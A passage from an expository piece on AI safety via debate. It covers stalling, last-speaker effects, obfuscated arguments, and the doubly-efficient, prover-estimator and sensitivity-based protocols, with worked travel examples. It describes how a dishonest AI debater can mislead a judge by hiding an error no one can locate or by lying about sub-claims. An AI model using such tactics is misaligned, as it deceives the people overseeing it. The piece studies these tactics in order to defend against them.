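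### Stalling

A debater can also use up the available time by raising problems that have good answers. Alice's objection about the passport, which Bob answered by pointing to the expedited service, is an example.

Suppose the traveller needs a new passport, but the expedited service will deliver it in time. The usual flight is also full, but another airline has a seat. The trip is therefore possible. Before the debate, the judge gives each problem and each solution an independent 1% chance, so the judge's estimate that the trip is possible starts at 98%. When Alice reveals that the traveller has no passport, the estimate drops to 1%. When Bob reveals the expedited service, the estimate rises to 99%.

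In a one-round debate, Bob wins if he speaks last, because he can solve whichever problem Alice raises. If he speaks first, he can solve only one problem in advance, so Alice raises the other and the estimate ends at 1%. Two rounds are enough for Bob to solve both.

Bob's position is even harder when a problem takes fewer turns to raise than to answer. If Alice has three problems and each takes two facts to answer, Alice needs three turns and Bob needs six. In a five-round debate, she wins no matter who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey point out that a dishonest debater can keep raising such problems until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

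### When the last speaker wins

In the one-round debate about the passport and the flight, the estimate ends at either 1% or 99%, depending only on who speaks first. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the debaters play well and swapping their order changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

Wherever the truth lies, it must be at least half the width of the range away from one end. A range 98 points wide therefore means a worst-case error of at least 49 points. In this example the worst-case error is 99 points, because the truth is 100% and the estimate can end at 1%.

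Having both sides speak at the same time, as in OpenAI's structured rounds, or choosing the order at random would make the contest fairer. But neither would give the judge more facts, so the answer could be just as inaccurate. A random order would also let organisers compare results across the two orders. In debates between people, they might find that the first speaker has an advantage over the second, since first impressions can last.

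A small gap doesn't mean the error is small. In the nine-round debate about ten facts, Bob shows nine of them and the estimate ends at 50%, whether he speaks first or last. The estimate for the lamp with evenly balanced switches is also 50% in either order. Both debates have large errors but no last-speaker advantage, so the test would not detect the errors.

### Evidence that adds up

Debate works much better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the question is whether a particular traveller would prefer Bali to Alaska. The judge can't look up the answer, but some facts make a preference for Bali more or less likely.

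The strength of such a fact is its *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the fact is under the two answers. A ratio of 4 for Bali means that the fact is four times as probable if the traveller would prefer Bali as it is if they would prefer Alaska. When the facts are independent, given the answer, the judge multiplies the odds by each ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

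final log-odds = prior log-odds + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + …

A fact that favours Alaska has a negative logarithm in this sum. Suppose the odds start even. Bob shows that the traveller chose somewhere warm for their last three vacations (a ratio of 4) and owns a snorkel (a ratio of 2). Alice shows that the traveller complained bitterly about their last long flight (a ratio of 3 for Alaska).

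odds = 1 × 4 × 2 ÷ 3 = 8 to 3, or 73%

log-odds = 0 + 1.39 + 0.69 − 1.10 = 0.98, which is the same 73%

This rule is additive, though it adds up evidence rather than costs. A given fact moves the log-odds by the same amount no matter what else the judge has seen, so the debaters don't need to plan a sequence. Bob and Alice each show their N strongest facts. Who speaks last makes no difference, the range shrinks to a single number, and both debaters do best by answering with that number.

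That number can still be wrong, because the judge hasn't seen the unused facts. In log-odds, the error is the total strength of Bob's unused facts minus the total strength of Alice's. After one round, with only the warm vacations and the long flight, the odds would be 4 to 3, or 57%. Adding the snorkel would raise that to 73%.

Facts left out of the debate matter most when one side has many weak ones. Suppose Alice also has 20 minor facts with a ratio of 1.2 each. In a two-round debate she has time for one of them, and Bali ends at 69%. But all 20 together multiply the odds for Alaska by about 38, so a judge who saw every fact would give Bali 6.5%.

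Independence is also a strong assumption. If the traveller bought the snorkel for one of those warm vacations, it may add almost no new evidence, and the estimate should be closer to 57% than 73%. Kovařík and Carey think independence is often a reasonable approximation when weighing pros and cons, such as when buying a car. They think it is an especially good one for questionnaire answers from unconnected people.

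### Stopping early

If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can tell how much the rest of the debate could change the outcome, because no later fact from Alice can be stronger than the last one she showed.

Suppose Bob answered 90% and Alice 10%, and whoever is closer to the judge's final probability wins. The dividing line is then 50%, or even odds. After three of five rounds, the odds are 20 to 1 in Bob's favour, and Alice's latest fact had a ratio of 1.5. Her two remaining facts can divide the odds by at most 1.5² = 2.25, which leaves nearly 9 to 1. The judge can stop, because Bob will still win. This stopping rule also gives a debater who is behind a reason to use strong facts early, since the debate might end before they get another chance.

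The same reasoning limits the error at the end of the debate, provided the judge knows how many facts matter. Suppose at most 14 facts bear on the question and the judge has seen ten. The odds are 8 to 1 for Bali, a probability of 89%, and neither side's last fact had a ratio above 1.5. If all four unseen facts favoured the same side, they would change the odds by a factor of at most 1.5⁴, or about 5. The estimate from all 14 facts would be between 61% and 98%, so Bali would still be ahead. If the odds had been 3 to 1, the unseen facts could have reversed the answer.

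### Facts that matter less and less

The judge can also stop before seeing every fact if there is a known limit on how much each one could change the answer. Suppose the most important fact can change it by at most L/2, the next by L/4, the next by L/8, and so on. The facts after the first N can together change the answer by at most L/2^N. Either debater can show those N facts alone, so if L is 1, five rounds bring the estimate within about 3 percentage points of the truth.

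Kovařík and Carey prove a version for arguments that carry less information. Each one reveals a single binary digit of a feature, which halves the range where its value could lie. For example, Bob might show that a fare is in the lower half of the possible prices, then that it is in the upper half of what remains. An honest debater can work through the features in this order:

- one digit of feature 1
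- another digit of feature 1, then one of feature 2
- another digit of features 1 and 2, then one of feature 3

After n such groups, which take 1 + 2 + … + n rounds, the error is at most L × (n + 2)/2^(n+1). If L is 1, this bound is 19 percentage points after ten rounds, 6 after 21 and 0.6 after 55. Kovařík and Carey give a simpler bound for N rounds, L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down, but for many shorter debates it is a little tighter than their proof supports.

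A weighted score meets this condition if its weights shrink quickly, but the lamp never does, because its last switch matters as much as its first. Someone also has to know the limits in advance, which is unusual outside cases such as surveys and repeated measurements.

### A judge who allows for selection

The ten-fact trip looks less hopeless if the judge considers that Alice, who knows all ten facts, chose which ones to show. She could have won at once by revealing a false one, so if she spends nine turns on wallpaper instead, the judge has good reason to think that none is false. This reasoning wouldn't obviously help with the lamp, where no single switch favours either side.

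*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares the two kinds of judge in an experiment. The judge is a small image classifier that sees four of an image's 36 cells, and a much stronger program chooses the cells. One version of the judge was trained only on randomly chosen cells, so it makes the same mistake as the judge in feature debate. When a single adviser chose the cells, a more skilful adviser led to fewer right answers because it found cells that misled the judge. Across six sets of images, accuracy was 3 to 23 percentage points lower than with an adviser that picked cells at random. When an opponent chose half the cells, accuracy stayed between 4 points below and 2 points above the level for random picks.

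Other judges trained on the cells the players chose. On handwritten digits, such a judge identified 92% correctly in a short debate where it saw only the cells, compared with 61% for the first judge on random cells. A judge trained without knowing who had revealed each cell got 87%, so knowing the source helped. But with these judges, debate no longer did meaningfully better than a single adviser. In this setting, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting a naive judge. The game was much simpler than an argument about a vacation, though, because it used four cells of a small image and the players couldn't explain anything.

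### Letting debaters make larger claims

An early critic of the paper objected that feature debate leaves out what makes debate powerful, which is that debaters can split the question as they argue and challenge each other on one part of it. Without these moves, the judge can use only the facts the debaters reveal. The critic argued that a fast judge could then settle only problems the judge could solve alone given those facts, rather than any problem in PSPACE.

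Several of the bad cases disappear when debaters can make larger claims. If Alice denies that all ten facts hold, Bob can ask her which one is false, and the judge checks it. If that question isn't allowed, the debaters can halve the list repeatedly, as in the prime-counting example, and reach a single fact in at most four steps. Halving also works for the lamp, since two debaters who disagree about all the switches must disagree about one half of them. Bob can counter stalling by claiming that every problem has a solution and making Alice name one that doesn't. He then has to answer only that problem.

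The critic was also less troubled by the remaining failures. If a question doesn't split neatly and the judge starts and ends at 50%, the debate hasn't helped, but it hasn't misled anyone either. The critic suggested that perhaps we should measure how much the debate improves the judge's belief, rather than how close the final answer is to the truth. The authors replied that this depends on the use. Someone might not act on a vague opinion but might act once a debate had convinced them, and then it matters a great deal whether the answer is right.

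They disagreed in a similar way about the lamp whose estimate swings back and forth. The critic said that a judge should be surprised in a very unlikely world, and that if guests flip each switch 10% of the time, they flip all three only once in a thousand times. The authors agreed, but pointed out that a judge with the wrong expectations would be surprised in ordinary worlds too. If guests really flip each switch 90% of the time and the judge believes 10%, all three are flipped in 73% of cases.

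On the main objection, Kovařík and Carey accepted that their particular examples fail once debaters can challenge each other's claims. Their paper had already said that such claims seem critical for debate to succeed. They suggested modelling them with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different claims depend on each other, although such networks are hard to build and slow to compute with. The critic doubted that this would be enough if the judge still learned only from the evidence presented.

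The authors meant the examples to illustrate general problems that they expect to recur in other forms. They suspect that under any set of rules, there is a limit to how long an argument a judge can follow, and that a true claim that needs a longer argument will lose. They couldn't say what such a claim would look like without a specific design to examine. A debater defending such a claim would need a way to convince the judge that the question is too hard to explain, and the rules would have to stop every other debater from using the same excuse.

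## When neither debater can find the false sub-claim

Bob won the dispute over the price of the Bali trip because he knew that Alice's figure for the flight was wrong. If he had known only that one of her four prices was wrong, he would have had to guess which to challenge. If he had guessed wrong, the judge would have checked a correct price, and Alice would have won.

Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often put an honest one in this position by giving an *obfuscated argument*, which contains an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best move in a debate might take too much computing to find. Barnes and Christiano then observed that people arguing in ordinary language could create such situations, and that the result looked much like honest play.

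### A number with unknown factors

A computer can tell that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. One simple test relies on the fact that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable test of this kind that is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is much harder, and nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer.

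Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose Alice says that it has no prime factors apart from itself. She picks a number X and claims separately that no such factor lies below X and that none lies above it. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could reliably identify a false one, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which nobody knows how to do.

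In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could pick the false count every time because the example assumed that he knew the true ones. Here he can only guess. The smaller factor of RSA-2048 is below the number's square root, and halving that range down to a single number takes about 1,024 steps. If Bob picks a half at random each time, his chance of ending at the factor is 1 in 2^1024, and 2^1024 has 309 digits.

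If Alice splits each claim into q pieces, repeats this for d steps and makes one of the final pieces false, a random path has a 1/q^d chance of reaching it. With ten pieces and six steps, that is one in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training would then need about q^d debates before Bob caught her once.

The example works only if factoring remains hard. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher factored a number from the same family using the company's model and idle graphics processors, but judges that RSA-2048 is still out of reach of ordinary computers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, also reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that rumours of a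 larger breakthrough spread in late November, without any published evidence. If a fast factoring method were found, the example could be replaced with any other problem where an error is easy to detect but hard to locate.

### What the judge sees

In his own argument, Bob states a lemma about prime numbers, shows that the lemma makes his test reliable, and concludes that RSA-2048 has factors. Alice can reply that one of his steps must be wrong, although she can't say which. Bob has just made the same objection to her argument, and the judge can't tell from their words alone who is right.

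Spot checks don't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are true or that exactly one is false. The judge checks 20 at random and finds them all true. A sound argument would always pass this check, and a flawed one would pass 98% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.5%. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check 948 steps. Barnes and Christiano say that a judge with the resources to do that could check everything and wouldn't need a debate.

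They don't think the factoring example itself would fool a judge. Bob could explain that the proof behind his test is fairly short, so Alice should be able to find any error in it, and her failure to do so is evidence for his argument. He could add that large factors are notoriously hard to find, so his failure to find one is hardly any evidence for hers. They worry about cases where the two arguments look alike. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so even experts can't always tell how easily they would have noticed a mistake.

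### The physics argument trees

The physics puzzles from OpenAI's debates provided more realistic cases. Barnes and Christiano present dishonest argument trees for questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the errors except going through every claim. At the early branches, it wasn't even clear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

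Barnes and Christiano also partly wrote out honest trees for comparison, and these were uncomfortably similar. Two already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so a judge would have to be more than 98% sure to be closer to 100%. On many leaves, the judge needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

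A third honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims but had reached a leaf on only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the claims as written. To fix that claim, the debater would have had to account for all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air.

These trees are suggestive, but they aren't a controlled experiment. Barnes told Filan that the team had found a number of such arguments convincing, but hadn't robustly shown that the tactic works or systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. She thought she might notice something odd about a mechanics argument, for instance if it avoided a simpler one based on energy, but she wouldn't know what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like. A judge usually doesn't know what a reasonable argument in the debated subject looks like either.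 The honest debater's suspicion is of little use unless the debater can explain it.

The problem may also be less common than the trees suggest. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, one commenter points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with factors, but in many subjects a lie may soon contradict something else the debater has said.

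A milder form of this difficulty has appeared in a trained system. In their debates about mathematics, Kenton and colleagues found that checking a solution could require deriving the answer independently, which is much harder than spotting one local error. This reduces the advantage that debate should have in theory, even when nobody has hidden anything.

### Debaters with limited computing power

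Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that real debaters may need far more computation to find the false sub-claim than to split the question into sub-claims.

Suppose the debaters can only do computations whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then trust only answers in a class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it quickly using random numbers. The whole proof has to be short enough for Merlin to write down, which falls short of the original hope that a short debate could verify an argument far too long for anyone to write. The NEXP result for cross-examination has the same weakness.

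*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a simple example in which an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. With recursion, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob points to the one that is wrong, and she explains only that one, for a total of 2,000. If Bob can't tell which step is wrong, she has to explain them all, which takes the full million steps.

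Even with these limits, debate might help people verify arguments too large to check unaided. But Barnes and Christiano write that those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

In iterated amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose a person asks whether RSA-2048 is prime and splits this into many questions, each asking whether a given range contains a factor. A model that always answers "no" will be right about nearly every range, but the person will combine its answers and wrongly conclude that the number is prime. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The person can't tell this split from a good one without working through all of it, and there is no opponent to object that the number failed a primality test.

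### Knowledge that comes from patterns

An honest debater may have good reasons for an answer but no short argument for it. Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident about many more questions than those experts could settle with an explicit argument that a layperson could check at every step. For example, an experienced physicist may trust a way of looking at a problem because it has worked on hundreds of others.

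In principle, the physicist could turn this experience into a debate by splitting it up. A model could claim that its rule of thumb worked well on the first half of its training data and equally well on the second half, and its opponent could challenge either claim. The debate would then keep halving the data until it reached a single example. But as Barnes told Filan, a model doesn't remember how well a rule did on each part of its training data. If the claimed overall record is false, neither debater knows which half to dispute, as in the factoring problem.

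The vacation question has this problem too. Suppose Alice predicts from hotel reviews that the traveller would dislike Bali. Bob argues the opposite, using 50 claims about how the traveller will feel at particular moments, such as Tuesday's lunch or the drive to the temple. Alice is confident that the week as a whole would disappoint, but she can't tell from the reviews which part would go wrong. If she thinks that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, she would honestly give each claim a 98% chance of being true. Looking at any single claim, the traveller would think that the debaters almost agree.

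Barnes thought this could improve somewhat, because debate rewards models for reasoning in ways they can explain. She still expected overseers to need another method for this kind of knowledge.

### Signs of an obfuscated argument

Bob's 50 claims have three features that should worry a judge. None of them proves that an argument is dishonest.

| Sign | Question for the judge | Why an honest debate may show it |
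|---|---|---|
| A long chain in which every step is required | Would one false step overturn the conclusion? | Mathematical proofs have this structure, and so did the honest physics trees |
| Sub-claims harder than the original question | Are the debaters less reliable on the pieces than on the whole? | An expert may have reached the answer by a shortcut that a layperson can't follow |
| Doubt spread evenly over the pieces | Does the opponent reject the conclusion but give every piece nearly the same high probability? | A dishonest opponent can respond to a sound argument in this way |

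The last sign appeared in the physics trees, where a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had assigned the probabilities one would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

Another possible sign is that the argument differs from the debater's real reason for believing the answer. But this can also happen with honest debaters, because a judge may not accept the intuitions they relied on. They then have to justify those intuitions or build a longer argument without them.

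### How far the proposed replies work

Both sides could write out their complete arguments before the debate starts, in language the judge understands, and each could then quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes and Christiano describe this as close to how debate would probably work in practice. It also avoids having to guess where to recurse. *Doubly-efficient debate*, a protocol with formal guarantees, takes this approach. The drawback is that the arguments can be very long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a large computer program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If a model's shortcut came from its training data, the full justification could be as long as that data.

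Even when an argument is short enough to write down, a judge's errors on individual claims can add up. The honest physics trees would have had at least 60 claims when complete. If a judge is right about each claim 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 60 right is only about 55%.

Bob could debate whether the structure of Alice's argument is suspicious. This should work for factoring, since he can explain why a search for factors is hard and point to the short proof of his test. It works less well when his suspicion comes from experience. A physicist may feel that one approach to a problem gets messy and another stays clean, but be unable to give a layperson any reason to agree. The debate about the argument then fails for the same reason as the debate about the answer.

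**Showing that a flaw would have been found.** A failed search is good evidence that an argument is sound only if the searcher usually finds the errors that exist. Suppose the judge thinks an argument has a 50% chance of containing an error, and the opponent looks for one and finds nothing. If the opponent finds 95% of such errors, the chance that the argument is flawed falls to about 5%. If the opponent finds only 2% of them, the chance falls only to 49.5%.

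*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes measuring this with planted problems. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says it doesn't, Bob reveals the factor, which shows the judge that Alice makes such claims without being able to support them.

The test requires that Bob can create a problem whose answer he knows, and that Alice can't tell it from the real ones. Factoring meets both requirements because Bob can choose the primes first and multiply them. The post also gives a counterexample, a proof-of-work puzzle based on a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles data and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The solver has to find an input that makes the function produce a particular kind of output. Bob can't start from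 the answer, because finding even one puzzle together with its solution takes the same long search.

Alice's copy could also answer "I don't know". This should count against her only if the planted problem is about as hard as the disputed one. According to the post's discussion, nobody has found a useful way to formalise this similarity in difficulty.

Giving the debaters more time works in some easier cases. If the question is which flight to Bali is cheapest, Alice may suspect there is a lower fare than Bob's but not have found it. She may find it with another hour of searching. The judge can give each side extra time in turn and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't help with factoring, because a long search usually shows no progress until it succeeds.

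For mathematical sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that the program Lean can check step by step, so that a single hidden error couldn't get through. Claims about whether somebody would enjoy a vacation have no such proofs, so their prover-estimator protocol and the later sensitivity-based one accept only arguments that a few small errors can't overturn. The prover-estimator protocol can't tell true arguments from false ones when they lack this property, so it rejects both.

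## Choosing a split that survives a few errors

If neither debater can find the false sub-claim in an argument, the remaining option is to change which arguments they may use. Three protocols do this, and in each, one debater defends an answer and the other checks it. From here on, Alice defends the answer, so she sometimes has to argue for Bali.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) starts with documents such as legal contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage has to be right, but no developer can pay experts to read every contract a model drafts in training. The paper's protocol has three steps.

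1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and rules on the disputed step.

The judge rules on only one step, whether the argument has a hundred steps or a hundred million. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less, which is why the method is called *doubly efficient*. The dishonest debater can have unlimited computing power and still lose, because a correct argument has no false step to attack, and an honest Bob can find a false step in an incorrect one by checking the steps in order.

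Alice can't use the factoring trick here because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. If factoring is as hard as the example assumes, she could never finish.

After training, Bob keeps checking Alice's work but no person takes part. The developer accepts her answer unless Bob objects.

For a tree as small as the vacation one, the natural method is for Alice to list every leaf fact, Bob to pick one, and the traveller to look it up. But the list grows quickly in larger trees. With 99 sub-claims at each of three steps, Alice would have to write out 99³ = 970,299 leaf facts.

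### When people disagree about a step

Some steps have no single right ruling because people disagree about them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and says that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

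If Bob doesn't object, the debaters still have to turn 75% into a yes or a no before the argument can continue. Each asks a fresh copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. As long as one copy picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks. The step counts as a yes if the result is at most 0.75.

Small errors in these probabilities can build up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if no step's probability is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount, where K is a number. An average meets this condition easily. If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 1% chance of answering wrongly, the share of yeses hardly changes. But whether an odd number of them said yes becomes a coin toss, because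 one more wrong answer always reverses the result, just as one more switch could always reverse the hotel lamp.

The number of people the judge has to ask grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. However, the constants in the proof are enormous. When K is 1, Alice's probability has to be within about a sixth of a percentage point of the sample's, and the judge needs about 20 million answers. Even then, one debate only gives the honest side a 60% chance of winning, so the organisers would have to repeat it. This part of the work is a proof of principle and would be impractical to run as written.

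### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, lets Alice go back to short arguments that she expands one piece at a time. Bob now only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw based on Bob's probability earns Alice a small reward if it matches her answer.
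2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into sub-claims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim and says how it depends on the others.
5. A random draw based on these probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and the combining rule turns the results into an answer to the claim.
6. The system compares this answer with Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice gains the difference if it is in the direction she predicted and loses it if it isn't.
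7. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 6 for it. In the last round, the judge's ruling on a leaf fact replaces the draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The rewards also grow from round to round, so the judge's ruling at the end counts most.

Suppose the claim is that most of 13 people with this traveller's tastes enjoyed Bali in January. Eight of them did, so the claim is true, and Alice says so. The traveller can phone any of the 13. The claim is split once. A matching first draw is worth 1/16, the comparison in step 6 counts for 1/4, and the phone call counts in full, so each reward is four times the one before. Here are Alice's average rewards for three ways Bob could play.

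| | Bob is accurate throughout | Bob says 40%, then lies about the visitors | Bob says 40%, then tells the truth about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Comparison with the sub-claims | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Phone call | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Alice's total | 0.0625 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

In the middle case, Bob wants his probabilities for the visitors to agree with his 40% for the claim. The majority disappears if two of the eight happy visitors were actually unhappy. So he splits the eight into four pairs and gives each pair a 15% chance of being the unhappy pair. That makes the claim false 60% of the time and leaves each visitor with an 85% chance of having been happy. Alice says 85% is too low for one of the visitors. The traveller phones that visitor, and Alice gains 0.15.

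In the last case, Bob gives the right answer for every visitor, so the draw always makes the claim true. Alice gains a quarter of the gap between 40% and 100%, which is also 0.15. Bob therefore loses more by lying, whether or not he maintains the lie.

### When Alice hides the error

Now suppose the right answer is no. Alice supports a yes with 50 claims that all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which.

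Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each of the 50 claims 98%, and says that exactly one of the 50 is false. In every draw, then, one of the 50 is false and so is the main claim, which makes his probabilities consistent. If Alice picks a claim and says that 98% is too low, she gains 0.02 in 49 cases out of 50 and loses 0.98 in the other, which averages to zero. She also never wins the first draw, so she gains nothing overall by lying, while an honest answer with a good split would have gained her something.

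Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do nearly this well against any dishonest Alice, a guarantee they call *soundness*. Their proof constructs Bob's probabilities step by step. It starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely, then repeatedly finds a mistake that Alice could exploit and corrects it a little. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because the corrections use the right answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would still have to find him.

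Such a Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the gap grows with the width of the split because he may have to track every combination. Thirteen visitors give 8,192 combinations, while 99 sub-claims give about 6 × 10²⁹. The proof is therefore useful only for narrow splits.

The guarantee also covers Bob's average result over many questions, and his best strategy can depend on how Alice plays. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

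The other guarantee, *completeness*, is that an honest Alice earns at least a certain amount, however Bob plays. It holds only if she knows the answer to every sub-claim and her split is stable.

### What makes a split stable

Stability limits how far small errors in the sub-claims can change the conclusion. A split is stable with a value of ρ if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. In the example of the 13 visitors, Bob used errors of 15% to change the conclusion's probability by 60%. He can't change it more with errors of that size, so ρ is 4.

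Without such a limit, Bob could be badly wrong about a claim and nearly right about all its sub-claims. Suppose Alice honestly supports a true claim with 50 facts, all true and all necessary. Bob could give the claim a probability of 0 and still give each fact 0.98, so Alice could show an error of only 0.02 on any one fact.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in 2026. The original version limited the error in each sub-claim's probability *given the answers before it*. Bob's trick with the pairs breaks that limit because, once one visitor in a pair turns out to be unhappy, Bob says the other certainly was too. The corrected version limits only the error in each sub-claim's overall probability, so it allows for errors that occur together. These can do more damage than independent errors. If each of the eight visitors independently had a 15% chance of being unhappy,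 the majority would disappear about 34% of the time rather than 60%.

The first definition also required ρ to be below 1, meaning that the conclusion changes by less than the sub-claims do. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever some set of errors can reverse the conclusion.

### Testing the split first

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Before the debate, everyone agrees on the combining rule, the number of steps d and a limit on ρ.

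1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and answers each one. If the rule doesn't turn those answers into the one she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her split. If it is above the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues on it.
5. After d steps, the judge checks a leaf fact. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

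Bob needs no opinion about which sub-claim is false. He only has to understand how they fit together.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system doing social science research. The system makes a statistical assumption that the reader would accept if most published papers on the subject supported it. If only 49 of 99 papers support the assumption, Alice's claim that most do is false by a single paper.

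She could lie about one paper and claim 50, and Bob would find it very hard to pick out the one false claim. But the split would fail the test in step 3, since a single error would reverse the conclusion. To pass, she has to claim a comfortable majority, such as 66. Then at least 17 of the 66 claims must be lies, and Bob has a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one by checking a single claim at random. A dishonest debater therefore has to tell more lies to pass the test, which makes them easier to find.

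Honest play is also a better strategy here than in prover-estimator debate, where it is the best choice only on average against an opponent who has adapted. Here it is each debater's best choice on every question, whatever the other debater does.

### How to calculate ρ

The measure ρ comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. It is called *fractional block sensitivity* there, and it equals the corrected measure of stability. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), it first appeared in work by Tal and by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan.

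Start with the answers Alice has given. A *sensitive block* is any set of those answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were wrong and the rest were right. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total:

ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

For the 13 visitors, any two of the eight happy ones form a sensitive block. Giving each of the eight a weight of ½ makes every such pair total 1, and the eight weights add up to 4. That sum can't be smaller, because the eight split into four separate pairs and each pair must total at least 1, so ρ is 4.

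That last argument is an example of a second way to calculate ρ, which *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes. This method puts weights on the blocks instead and makes the total weight as large as possible, with the limit that the weights of the blocks containing any one sub-claim can't add up to more than 1. Both methods always give the same number.

Bob also uses the weights to choose what to check, picking sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

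| Rule and Alice's answers | Errors that reverse the conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of finding a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | Any 17 of the 66 | About 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | Any one of the 50 | 50 | 2% |
| All of q facts, every one true | Any one | q | 1/q |
| All of q facts, one false | The false one | 1 | Certain |
| Any of q facts, one true | The true one | 1 | Certain |
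| Any of q facts, none true | Any one | q | 1/q |
| A lamp with q switches | Any one | q | 1/q |
| If–then, where the two branches disagree | The condition or the branch in use | 2 | 1/2 |

A split is dangerous when one error is enough to make the answer wrong and that error could be anywhere. When Alice says that the trip is possible because one airline has a seat, her whole case depends on that airline, but ρ is only 1 because Bob knows where to look. So ρ doesn't measure how much damage one error can do.

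### Repeating the test at every step

A dishonest Alice has to defend a false claim at the start. At each step, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking another false claim, so after d steps the judge finds a false leaf fact with a chance of at least:

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = 1/ρᵈ

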